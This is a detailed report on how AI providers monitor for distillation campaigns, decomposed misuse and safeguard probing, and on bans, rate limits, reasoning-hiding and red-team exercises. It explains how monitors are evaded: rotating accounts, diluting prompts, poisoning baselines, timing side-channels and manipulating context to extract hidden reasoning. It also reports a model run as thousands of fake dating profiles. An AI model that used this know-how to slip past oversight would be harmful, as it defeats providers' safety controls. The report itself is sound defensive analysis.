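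Giving the monitor a memory helped, but it mattered which prompts it kept. A monitor that rereads a user's most recent prompts is easy to defeat, because harmless prompts soon push the suspicious ones out of view. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's whole history and had a second model read them together. The score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the small guard model read them, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a much larger general model. Recognising a pattern across scattered questions evidently takes a more capable model than judging them one by one.

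When set to catch 90% of attackers, the monitor still flagged between four and seven harmless users for each attacker. (The paper calls the underlying figures false positive rates, but in every row they and the precision figures add up to one, so they appear to be the share of flagged users who were harmless.) Its results stayed about the same when the attacker hid each harmful prompt among thousands of harmless ones, whereas almost every flag from a monitor without memory was then a mistake.

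These numbers don't transfer directly to a real service. The harmless prompts in the test were also about hazardous subjects, whereas most of a provider's customers don't ask about these subjects and would be easier to clear. But attackers are far rarer among real customers than in the test, so a given flag would be less likely to be right.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) also found that memory helps. Their monitor keeps a list of the components of an attack that a user has obtained, such as a fake login page, and flags the user when the list covers enough of what experts say the attack requires. It caught 75.0% of attacks, and about 95% of its flags were correct. A monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. But the memory-based monitor can recognise only the kinds of attack that experts have already broken down into components.

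Both monitors depend on the attacker keeping the same account. If the attacker opens a new one for each piece of the task, each account's history is nearly empty. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that changing accounts takes money and effort and may itself look unusual, and that identity checks would make it more expensive. Their argument is reasonable for amateurs but much weaker for operators like Alibaba's, who moved to a second pool of accounts almost at once.

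### Linking conversations by their content

Davis Brown and a partly different team have since built a monitor that can connect conversations without knowing who sent them (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). They tested it on a simulated attack in which a coordinating model divided hacking exercises into tasks that looked like ordinary engineering and gave them to AI agents on separate accounts. In a preliminary comparison, an ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks divided within one conversation, but only about 20% of those divided among accounts.

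The new monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the request, together with the conversation so far, a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of similar conversations. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
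4. If there is enough reason for concern, a second language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier conversations in the cluster and decides whether to allow it.

The clusters are mainly for speed. Comparing every new request with every earlier conversation would soon become too slow. Comparing it with clusters is faster because there are far fewer of them.

A request can trigger the fourth step if it looks suspicious by itself, but not suspicious enough to refuse outright. A cluster of moderately suspicious conversations can also trigger it once their highest scores add up to more than a set threshold, even though no single conversation would justify action. The second model is also instructed to give more weight to similar activity in different sessions than to repetition within one session, since a user who keeps rephrasing the same question may just be stuck.

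Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among harmless conversations taken from public records of AI agents writing software and using websites. They tried ten and then a hundred harmless conversations for each attack conversation. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
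|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1 to 87.2% | 2.35 to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The clustering monitor is clearly better. When both monitors caught 85% of attacks in the heavier traffic, it wrongly refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the ordinary monitor. The ordinary monitor was still quite useful, because an attack with dozens of steps gives it dozens of chances to detect the attack, and some of the disguises were evidently imperfect. A more careful attacker would presumably do better against both.

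The clustering monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. The attacker completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection instead of 37.2, though 25 steps is still a lot of hacking. These figures appear to be 99th percentiles, so they describe nearly the slowest detections. The clustering monitor was also catching more attacks at that setting (85.0% against 68.3%), so some of the speed may have come from a more sensitive threshold.

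The extra work added a negligible delay for about 99% of requests, since most never reach the second model. The rest take noticeably longer. This is a minor inconvenience for honest users, but an attacker who times the answers might be able to tell which requests reached the second model, much as they might learn something from a pause in mid-answer.

According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. The table shows that detection gets harder for both monitors, but it doesn't show the shrinking advantage clearly because the false alarm rates differ between the two mixes. In a real provider's traffic, harmless conversations would outnumber harmful ones by much more than a hundred to one. Even at the lowest false alarm rate in the table, 1.47%, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse nearly 15,000 of them. It would have to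 use a stricter threshold, which would catch fewer attacks, or investigate flagged conversations instead of refusing them.

The researchers also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The attackers made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They had far more help than a real prober gets, since they could see the suspicion scores and clusters and wipe the monitor's memory.

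They found that changes in wording could scatter one attack over neighbouring clusters, which delayed the closer look. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. In response, they had the monitor check several related clusters at once and removed duplicates from its memory. They say an attacker who works very hard at disguise can still complete part of a task.

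In the same exercise, the monitor was also good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't built for, because the attackers kept reusing variations of the same attempt from different accounts. The more related attempts the monitor had processed from other sessions, the more likely it was to flag the next one. A long history within a single conversation made much less difference. These results matter more for probing than the main experiment does, because someone who tests a provider by trying one variation after another produces the same pattern, even if they change accounts.

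*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsher test of ten monitoring policies, including an adaptation of this clustering design. In this test, harmless users asked for the same pieces of code as the attackers. When the provider couldn't link the accounts, none of the policies stopped divided attacks without blocking too many harmless requests.

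### Telling a campaign from ordinary coordination

In distillation, by contrast, the individual requests may be entirely innocent, such as school mathematics problems, so there are no suspicion scores to add up. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, examines what a provider can still learn from the prompts alone if it has failed to link the accounts through payments, devices or network addresses.

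A monitor can look for groups of accounts that behave unusually alike, but it will always find some harmless ones. Students in the same class ask about the same homework, and a company's software sends near-identical prompts from several accounts. To be noticed, a campaign has to look more distinctive than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. Khilar calls this the "benign-coordination barrier". To measure it, a provider scores every group of harmless accounts for distinctiveness and records the highest score each week. The barrier is the score that this weekly maximum exceeds in only a small fraction of weeks, α, which is the false alarm rate the provider is willing to accept. The provider can calculate it without having seen a campaign.

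If ordinary users sometimes behave exactly like the campaign, there is a limit to how often any monitor can catch it. Suppose a lookalike group turns up in a fraction π of weeks, and the monitor catches the campaign with probability q. It will also flag the lookalikes with probability q, causing false alarms in at least π × q of weeks. To keep false alarms to at most a fraction α of weeks, q can be at most α/π. If α is 1% and a lookalike group turns up in one week out of five, no monitor can catch the campaign with probability above 5%.

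A campaign that differs even slightly from ordinary use becomes easier to detect over time, because the evidence accumulates. Let D be the average amount of evidence that one week adds (technically, the relative entropy between the monitor's weekly scores with and without a campaign). The monitor can raise the alarm once the total reaches about ln(1/α), which takes about ln(1/α)/D weeks. When α is 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so the alarm comes after roughly nine weeks if D is 0.5 and 46 weeks if D is 0.1. Making the accounts look more ordinary lowers D, which delays the alarm but doesn't prevent it. The formula describes the best possible test and assumes that the campaign continues and that each week's evidence is independent of the last.

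Khilar also works out how much an attacker could take while staying hidden. Suppose a fraction p of ordinary prompts would be useful to the attacker anyway. If the attacker sends n prompts and m more of them are useful than would be normal, the evidence against them is about m²/(2p(1 − p)n). Keeping this below ln(1/α) gives

m ≈ √(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α)).

This is a square-root law, so four times as many prompts allow only twice as many extra useful ones. In Khilar's data, p was 1.48% for mathematics. An attacker who sends 1,640 prompts a week for twelve weeks sends 19,680 in total. About 290 of these would be useful even if the accounts behaved like ordinary users, and the attacker could add only about 51 more. This limit assumes that the provider already knows which accounts to watch. If it doesn't, the attacker could add more.

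#### The test on real conversations

Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised internet address as an account. In each test week, Khilar replaced 50 accounts with a simulated campaign in which each account sent about as many prompts as a typical user.

The monitors summarise the topics each account asks about, compare them with the previous four weeks of traffic, and look for accounts that depart from normal together. The earliest version, the two-scale test, was easily skewed by individuals with a narrow interest, such as someone who asks only about chemistry. A later version, hollowed selection, checks only whether accounts depart from normal in the same direction, regardless of how far each one departs. A third, multi-outlier selection, checks up to 20 candidate groups instead of one.

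Khilar developed these monitors on one set of weeks, then froze them and ran them once on 17 later weeks. This guards against tuning a monitor until it happens to fit the data. Khilar also wrote down 184 predictions before the experiments and published them all, including the 74 that failed. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm in the later weeks.

| Activity | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
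|---|---|---|---|
| Simple campaign (mathematics problems) | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Same campaign, half ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign built to be hardest to detect | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Honest test of a model from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Honest test of a model from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The monitors caught the simple campaign in 86 to 100% of weeks. In the development weeks, monitors that judged accounts separately had caught almost none of these campaigns, so nearly all the detections came from looking across accounts. But the campaign was easy to spot partly because it stuck to one subject. In the development weeks, the two-scale test caught a campaign only about 1% of the time when it used a broad mixture of instructions.

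The false alarm rate was nearly twice the 1% target, which is good for this problem. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), by Liu, Guo and Dong, had reported good results from comparing a whole window of traffic with past harmless traffic. When Khilar ran that method on the development weeks with the same 1% target, it gave false alarms in 11.6% of weeks. Real users' interests change from week to week, so a threshold that works in one period may not work in a later one. One measure of how closely harmless accounts' activity moved together roughly doubled between Khilar's two periods.

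Mixing in ordinary prompts defeated two of the three monitors but not hollowed selection. Diluting an account's prompts makes its departure from normal smaller without changing the direction. Campaigns that grew slowly during the weeks used to set the monitors' baseline of normal activity were a more serious problem. Detection by hollowed selection fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two monitors caught almost nothing. Khilar recommends keeping an old, frozen copy of the baseline for comparison. In an earlier trial with the two-scale test, this restored some of the lost detection but caused false alarms in about 5% of weeks.

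#### What hiding cost the attacker

Khilar also trained a small model on the answers from each campaign to measure what the attacker would gain. The model initially solved 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on the answers to 3,000 prompts from the simple campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. Of the campaigns that evaded every monitor, the most effective raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much. The campaign built to be hardest to detect raised it by only 2.2 points.

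So in this test, the attacker lost at least 58% of the benefit by staying hidden. That figure is unreliable because it comes from one small model, trained twice, and a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems out of 400. The attacker also lost nothing by hiding when the model being trained already had most of the skill. One such model gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and no more than that from 900. An attacker in that position could finish long before any monitor had gathered enough evidence.

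Attackers may keep much of what they gained even if their campaign is detected. A cautious version of the two-scale test, set to have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, took three weeks to flag even the simple campaign. By then the small model had gained 12.7 points, compared with 15.9 after 10,000 prompts. Acting on the first weekly alarm was faster, but it led to a false alarm in about a quarter of 16-week periods without a campaign.

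#### From hundreds of accounts to hundreds of thousands

The biggest doubt about these results is whether they hold at scale. The campaign's 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test. They would make up only 0.05% of 100,000 accounts, which is a modest number for a large provider. When Khilar reduced the campaign's share to 2.5% or less, no monitor both caught it reliably and kept false alarms near the target.

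The monitor missed the campaign in larger populations because it picked the wrong group of accounts to examine. The campaign's accounts still scored above the threshold when Khilar pointed the monitor at them. A provider that has already identified some of the accounts by other means can therefore get much more out of the same method, so prompts may be more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar recovered 96 to 100% of the campaign's accounts in populations of up to 10,000, though this assumed that the provider knew how large the campaign was.

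Some real campaigns have also been easier to spot than the simulated ones, and others harder. Khilar notes that Anthropic connected the Alibaba accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt, and their volume alone should have attracted attention. Moonshot's relay was much harder to spot because it spread real customers' requests thinly over its accounts. A monitor that checks only prompts can't detect such traffic if it is indistinguishable from that of ordinary users. Khilar didn't simulate a relay, and providers may be able to detect one in other ways, such as by checking whether an account mixes several people's conversations.

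Khilar also suggests an experiment in which the provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watches whether the work moves to other accounts. Because the choice is random, the attacker can't prepare for those weeks or corrupt the baseline. In simulations with 250 or 2,500 accounts, the experiment detected every campaign that moved its work to other accounts. But it also wrongly flagged an honest team with a backup system in 82 to 98% of runs, took twelve weeks, and slowed down any innocent customers in the group.

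### False alarms on researchers and evaluators

Companies and academics routinely test AI models by sending them a standard set of questions, sometimes from several accounts. Khilar's monitors can't distinguish this from distillation, as the table shows. They flag accounts that change topic together, and nothing in the prompts reveals their purpose. An evaluator and a distiller may even send the same prompts and differ only in whether they train a model on the answers. Tests that cover many subjects are less likely to trigger an alarm. In the development weeks, such a test set off the two-scale alarm only 2 to 7% of the time.

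Researchers who work on dangerous subjects face a similar risk from monitors that look for harmful tasks. In the 2025 experiment by Brown and colleagues, the monitor wrongly flagged harmless users who asked about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Their closest real equivalents are scientists and security staff.

The clustering monitor's low false alarm rates are little evidence of how often it would flag security professionals, because the harmless traffic in the test came from general software and web tasks. Brown and colleagues treated hacking exercises as forbidden for the experiment, although security professionals use them for training, and they warned the second model in its instructions that this policy can block legitimate defensive work. A team of defenders examining the same vulnerability from several accounts could easily resemble an attack divided among accounts.

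This is a strong reason not to ban accounts automatically after a cross-account alarm. Khilar recommends human review, and the alarms seem well suited to it. When the two-scale test caught a campaign in the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, although it flagged fewer than a third of the campaign's accounts. A reviewer would have a short list to check, and could look at payment details or contact the customer. Evaluators could also declare their accounts in advance, but a distiller could claim to be an evaluator.

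### Small probes and full campaigns

The three studies set attackers and monitors against each other under quite different conditions.

| | User history (2025) | Clustering (May 2026) | Prompts only (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What connects the requests | The same account | Similar content | A shared change of topic |
| Harmless traffic | Questions on hazardous subjects | Public records of AI agents at work | Real ChatGPT conversations |
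| Attacker's presence | As little as one prompt in 4,000 from a user | About 9% or 1% of conversations | 14 to 50% of accounts in the main tests |
| When the monitor acts | After each prompt | Before each answer | Once a week |

The October study is the most realistic about ordinary users because it uses real conversations, and these users turned out to be less predictable than a simulation would suggest. But WildChat consists of people chatting, whereas most distillers connect through software, and business customers may be more coordinated than private ones. The May study is more realistic about speed, since each request had to be judged before it was answered. In both studies, the attacker was far easier to find than in a large provider's traffic, so the detection rates are probably too high.

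None of the studies was meant to measure how well a provider can catch someone who is only testing its defences, but their designs suggest that this depends on what the person sends.

The clustering monitor should work best against a prober who tries many versions of a forbidden request, because each failed attempt adds evidence that can help flag the next, even from a new account. The laboratory that sent Anthropic more than twelve thousand requests would have been well suited to this kind of detection, though its techniques might have varied so much that its requests fell into different clusters.

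A few careful requests would probably escape detection. The clustering monitor counts suspicious conversations together only when several fall in one cluster, and a greeting sent to check a stolen key isn't suspicious. Khilar's main tests left out accounts that sent fewer than ten prompts in a week, and a trial lasting a few days would end before weekly evidence could accumulate. However, as with any monitor that reacts only to scale, an attacker who sends so few requests would also learn little.

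If the provider misses the trial run, it may still find it after the full campaign begins. If it catches some of the campaign's accounts, it could search its records for earlier accounts that asked similar things, much as Khilar recovered the rest of a campaign from 30% of its members. The search might also reveal what the attacker learned from the trial run. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only if the provider still had the earlier conversations.

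## Account checks, rate limits and responses that reveal less

Someone who tests a provider's defences needs accounts, enough requests to rule out luck, and results they can interpret. A provider can make each test harder to run, limit how many tests one attacker can run, or make the results less informative. These measures also affect honest customers, who far outnumber attackers.

### The price of a test

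A test costs roughly the price of an account divided by the number of tests the account survives, plus the charge for the request. Suppose an account costs $20 to set up and lasts for a hundred tests. Running twelve thousand tests, as many as the unnamed laboratory ran against Claude, would take 120 accounts, costing $2,400. If the provider banned each account after five tests, the attacker would need 2,400 accounts, costing $48,000.

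A company that trains large models can afford either sum, but it may struggle to find 2,400 convincing identities. Identity checks and quick bans therefore work best together, because a check does little to stop an attacker who can run the whole trial from one verified account, and a ban does little if the attacker can open a new account in a minute.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI routinely requires proof of identity from every customer. This is easier for most customers, but an attacker can open many accounts and abandon any that are asked for proof. Payment checks have a similar weakness, since Alibaba's operators used virtual cards. Payment details may be more useful for linking accounts that share a card than for keeping attackers out.

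In its account of Anthropic's advice on distillation, the trade website AI News recommends stronger verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it calls common weak points. These customers may also find it hardest to prove who they are. A new company has little history, and an independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them. Some people have no suitable documents, and others have good reason not to give a foreign company a copy of their passport. Collecting many identity documents also gives attackers something worth stealing.

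Providers can reduce these drawbacks by asking for more proof only when someone wants more powerful access. The Frontier Model Forum lists tiered access, staged deployment and user verification among its members' practices. Anthropic took this furthest with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations. This restriction stops attackers without an account from testing the model's safeguards, and makes a banned account hard to replace. But it also keeps out independent researchers who might have found weaknesses. It depends on the approved organisations' security too, and outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos with a contractor's help.

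Stolen API keys let an attacker skip all of these checks. Providers could search public code and apps for exposed keys, as thieves do, but they would have to be quick to cancel the keys first. Anthropic found that the ShinyHunters affiliate who searched 1.8 million Android apps had automated the work on ten rented servers, which immediately sent each confirmed find to a chat group. Cancelling a key without warning can break its owner's software, while warning the owner first gives a thief more time to use it.

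Anthropic also charges for some of the requests it blocks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic resumed these charges on 24 September, for categories in which its systems record a false alarm rate below 0.1%. That rate is low for a single request, but an AI agent may send hundreds of requests to complete one task. At exactly 0.1%, a task of 500 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one mistaken block if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, so most customers would never see a mistaken block, while a few whose work resembles distillation would see many and pay for them.

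### Limits on accounts and limits on groups

Rate limits cap how many requests a customer can send in a given period. A limit on each account does little against an attacker with many accounts. The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, which an account sending 100 requests a day would reach in a week.

Suppose a provider allows each account 100 requests a day, and an attacker with 1,000 accounts wants to run 12,000 tests. Each account needs to send only 12 requests, so the attacker can finish on the first day without any account coming near its limit. If the provider links the accounts and limits the whole group to 500 requests a day, the same tests take 24 days. Opening more accounts doesn't help if the provider links those too.

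A limit on an organisation stops a customer from getting a larger allowance by creating more keys, but an attacker can get around it by registering false organisations. A limit on a linked group can cover those organisations too, as long as the provider finds nearly all of the accounts. The table shows what happens if the provider misses some of the 1,000 accounts.

| Accounts the provider fails to link | Most requests the attacker can send in a day | Time needed for 12,000 tests |
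|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 24 days |
| 10 | 1,500 | 8 days |
| 100 | 10,500 | just over a day |
| All 1,000 | 100,000 | under 3 hours |

Missing 1% of the accounts triples the attacker's allowance. But a provider that links accounts too readily will slow down unrelated users. A thousand students on a university network who each ask five questions a day would send ten times the group limit in this example. A shared network alone is therefore too little evidence for a strict limit, though a shared network, payment card and pattern of requests together might be enough.

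Attackers can also infer from group limits which accounts the provider has linked, because those accounts slow down together. To hide this, the provider could keep watching the group for a while before limiting it, but more requests would get through in the meantime.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, individual accounts with the traffic of a large business, and subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price. The last sign matters because the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. All three signs can be innocent. For example, a startup may use its full allowance on the day it launches a product, and many people who pay a flat monthly fee try to get their money's worth.

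Distillers also plan around limits. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, describes pools of premium accounts that spread requests to avoid usage limits, and central systems that route requests partly by available quota. When one account reaches its limit, such a system can switch to another.

Anthropic sets stricter limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Radar Digital. This is fairer than a low limit for everyone, because it depends on what each account has done. But an attacker who makes one attempt from each of a thousand accounts avoids the stricter limits unless the provider links the accounts.

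### Hiding the model's reasoning

Attackers learn little from tests with uninformative results, even if the tests are cheap and unlimited. OpenAI's and Anthropic's most recent defences concentrate on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, partly because that reasoning is valuable training data. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* adds that extracted reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer. That might include which rule the model applied when it declined a doubtful request, which would help an attacker a great deal.

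OpenAI's API shows customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that OpenAI tested the effect of this restriction by training copies of the same student model on either a stronger model's exact reasoning or the summaries and final answers that customers get. The students trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

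Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning doesn't help if an attacker can persuade the model to repeat the original. In a campaign that began in early July, the operators manipulated their exchanges with OpenAI's models until the protected reasoning reappeared. They did this without breaking the company's encryption or getting into its stored conversations.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two of OpenAI's countermeasures. A classifier checks whether a model has copied its reasoning into the instructions it sends to outside software. The API also discards the model's reasoning if someone edits a message that came before it, so an attacker can't change the context and then ask the model to explain that reasoning.

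Anthropic has taken similar steps. It uses a two-stage classifier to recognise extraction attempts, and it restricts the transfer of reasoning between models, conversations and accounts. Without the restriction between accounts, an attacker with many accounts might collect reasoning with one and try to unlock it with another. Since 31 August, new API accounts have also been unable to edit some earlier parts of a conversation on compatible models, which meant some customers had to update their software.

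Both companies report large improvements. In OpenAI's internal test, the success rate for extracting reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to 新智元, the test used six AI models as attackers. At these rates, an attacker who sent 12,000 requests would succeed 24 times, compared with almost 6,500 before. Those 24 successes could still matter if the attacker could reliably repeat one of them, so the provider also has to detect the 11,976 failed attempts.

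Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that its new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%. The estimate comes from real attackers, which makes it more relevant than a laboratory test. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so if some distillers found a way to avoid recognition, the estimate would overstate the reduction. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic says it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new protections, and doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

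O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. O'Shei acknowledges that reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what an agent is doing, but it is often the first sign that something is going wrong. Without it, an agent may run for longer before anyone notices a mistake, perhaps until it has deleted something important. A summary preserves some of this benefit, and customers can still check what the agent does. But if the summary leaves out a sentence that would have worried them, they may notice the problem only after the damage is done.

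### Acting against the whole network

If a provider bans accounts one at a time, the attacker can compare the accounts banned early with those banned later. Banning the whole network at once prevents most of these comparisons and forces the attacker to replace everything at the same time.

Anthropic aims to do this with proxy services once it has traced the accounts to an organisation. Its *Threat Intelligence* page describes the same order for its investigations generally. The team detects suspicious activity, investigates it and, where the evidence allows, identifies who is responsible. It then bans the accounts and uses what it has learned to improve its defences. OpenAI also bans whole networks of distillers, removing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元. The rate rose markedly in the summer of 2026.

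Investigations take time, but Anthropic also wants to act quickly. Radar Digital reports that it has closed tens of thousands of accounts associated with distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began. That is much faster than in the 2025 espionage case, where detection alone took up to two weeks. Closing accounts within two hours is enough to disrupt a campaign that needs weeks of answers, but perhaps not to stop a trial. At the Alibaba operation's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an attacker could send 12,000 requests in about six minutes and almost 250,000 in two hours.

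A fast ban also leaves less time to find the rest of the network. Anthropic could resolve this conflict by immediately banning networks it recognises and investigating unfamiliar ones before banning them, though it hasn't said publicly that it does this. The theory of delayed responses would also support this approach, provided that the unfamiliar network isn't doing serious harm in the meantime.

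Group bans can punish people for what others in their group did. 新智元 compares them to collective punishment, because one exposed account can get every account connected to it banned. The risk is greatest for people who don't know they are using a proxy service, such as Moonshot's customers, who thought they were using Kimi.

Outsiders can rarely check the evidence either. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the July campaign but offered no hard evidence. The lack of evidence is a good reason to be cautious about the accusation, but a weaker objection to the bans, because a provider can ban a network without knowing which company the accounts work for, as long as it knows they are working together to break its rules.

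Appeals give some idea of how often bans are mistaken. In the first half of 2026, the number of appeals was about 3.5% of the number of bans Anthropic issued. Anthropic reversed roughly one ban for every ten appeals, or about 0.4% of the number issued. The true error rate could be higher, because some wrongly banned users don't appeal, perhaps because opening a new account is easier. These totals cover every kind of ban, so we can't tell from them whether group bans are more or less accurate than others.

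### Altering answers in secret

*US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the US agencies advise a provider to alter answers secretly when it is highly confident that a request is malicious.

If the method works, the attacker wastes money on poor training data and doesn't find out they were detected. A block or a ban can't do both. But the secrecy also harms customers the provider suspects by mistake. They would know about a ban and could appeal it, but if they get slightly worse answers, they may blame the model, or not notice and rely on a wrong answer.

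A provider therefore needs high confidence that an account belongs to a distiller before altering its answers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and its monitor flags 90% of the distillers and 0.1% of the honest customers. It would flag 900 distillers and 999 honest customers, so more than half of those receiving altered answers would be honest. If the monitor flagged only 0.01% of honest customers, about 100 would still receive altered answers, or one in ten of those affected.

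Researchers who evaluate models are especially likely to be given altered answers by mistake, because evaluation is hard for cross-account monitors to distinguish from distillation. An altered answer could make a model look less capable than it is, or hide a danger the evaluation was meant to find, and the researchers would unknowingly publish the wrong result. A provider could avoid this by exempting recognised evaluators and telling them about the policy. Independent researchers it doesn't know could still receive altered answers, and some of them test models without telling the provider because they want to see what ordinary customers get.

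Distillers check the answers they receive, so they would probably soon discover a fixed alteration. Varying the alterations would make them harder to distinguish from a model's normal inconsistency, but it would also make it harder for the provider to trace and correct mistakes.

The protests in June against Anthropic's hidden limits showed that customers object to this kind of secrecy. AI News also stresses that measures that make answers less useful for distillation mustn't worsen the service for legitimate customers. Hiding the model's exact reasoning from everyone comes closer to meeting that condition than secretly altering responses, because customers know about it and their final answers stay the same. Secret alteration is easier to justify against a network that the provider has already investigated than against an account that a classifier has just flagged.

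### From detection to an exercise

How a provider first responds to a suspicious account affects how much it can learn about the rest. Investigators need the conversations, payment details and network addresses, and a record of which monitors were running and how strictly they were set. Without that record, they may not be able to tell whether a request got through because the attacker found a weakness or because the threshold was different that week. They also need to save the evidence before the usual deletion date, though there may be little to save for customers with a zero data retention agreement.

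The provider should then search for linked accounts before banning any of them. It can start with accounts that share a payment card or relay. It can also look for earlier, small trials that used similar requests, since these may show what the attacker had already learned. If the activity is dangerous, the provider can block the harmful requests but leave the accounts open while the search continues.

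After the ban, investigators should keep the case open and watch for replacement accounts, like Alibaba's second pool. These may show which of the provider's clues the attacker noticed and changed.

A provider can use an authorised exercise to measure what share of attackers it catches, because it knows how many test accounts it has planted. It can't measure this from real cases. The Frontier Model Forum lists several ways to test safeguards, including outside attackers, bug bounties and exercises in which one team attacks while another defends. It recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, since parts that work on their own may fail in combination.

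To measure detection and response, the attacking team would open accounts as outsiders do and run a small trial, then a larger campaign, without telling the investigators which traffic was theirs. The provider could then record the time to detection, how many of the accounts the investigators linked, and how many honest customers they banned. A few senior people would need to know about the exercise so they could stop it before anyone called the police or banned a real customer.

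The provider can use the rule of three too. If investigators catch 60 out of 60 independent test accounts, the provider can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of accounts like them. Catching all 60 is much weaker evidence if they share a relay, just as an attacker learns little when 60 linked accounts survive. The result also applies only to the kind of attacker that the team imitated.

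OpenAI's automated attackers make it easy to repeat part of such a test whenever a model or classifier changes. They test whether a model reveals its reasoning, but not whether anyone would notice the campaign or find the other accounts. Telling attackers which layer stopped them, as OpenAI did with the four firms it hired, helps them find weaknesses quickly. To learn how much an outsider could discover, a provider should give the attacking team only the messages an ordinary customer would see.

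The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral shows why both sides should agree on the rules before an exercise starts. For an exercise on misuse, the agreement should say which harmful subjects the team may use and what happens to any dangerous answers. It should also require the team to keep its own timed log, so that the provider can compare the time of each test with the time its investigators noticed it.

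## Sharing and publishing threat information

A provider can investigate only what happens on its own service, and OpenAI pointed out in February 2026 that many attackers use several. It had given examples in October 2025. A cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and asked it what more they could automate with DeepSeek. The operators of a probably Russian influence operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see these requests, but not what the attackers then did with the other models.

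Spreading work over several providers also weakens cross-account monitors. One provider's monitor may add up a hundred mildly suspicious requests and react, but if the attacker divides them among four providers, each receives about 25, which may not be enough to reach any threshold.

### A dating-app fraud that used several models

In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a Chinese studio that had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but Claude ran about three quarters of the profiles. In two weeks, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them. Gig workers ran the other profiles and handled live video calls and anything else Claude couldn't do.

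The studio used other companies' models for other tasks. A small model suggested replies for the gig workers, rated faces for attractiveness and checked photos. An image-editing model made the profile pictures.

Even Anthropic found this hard to recognise from the conversations, because Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app and neither the deception nor the charges to customers were visible in any single exchange. A company whose model only edited the portraits would have had even less evidence. Anthropic could tell that company what the portraits were for, presumably because the studio had also used Claude to write the software.

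Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies and sent Apple and Google the details relevant to their app stores. The studio had built the apps to behave differently during store review and varied their code so the stores wouldn't link them. Anthropic gave the stores the publisher names, so they could look directly for links between the apps.

Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts the other AI companies closed, or whether Apple and Google removed the apps, so it's unclear how much difference the information made. The case is still good evidence that one company can hold information that others need.

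### Which channels exist

Some of the channels for this kind of information are operating, while others are only promises or proposals.

| Channel | What it carries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements between individual companies | Indicators and findings from investigations | Operating |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Operating among members since 2025 |
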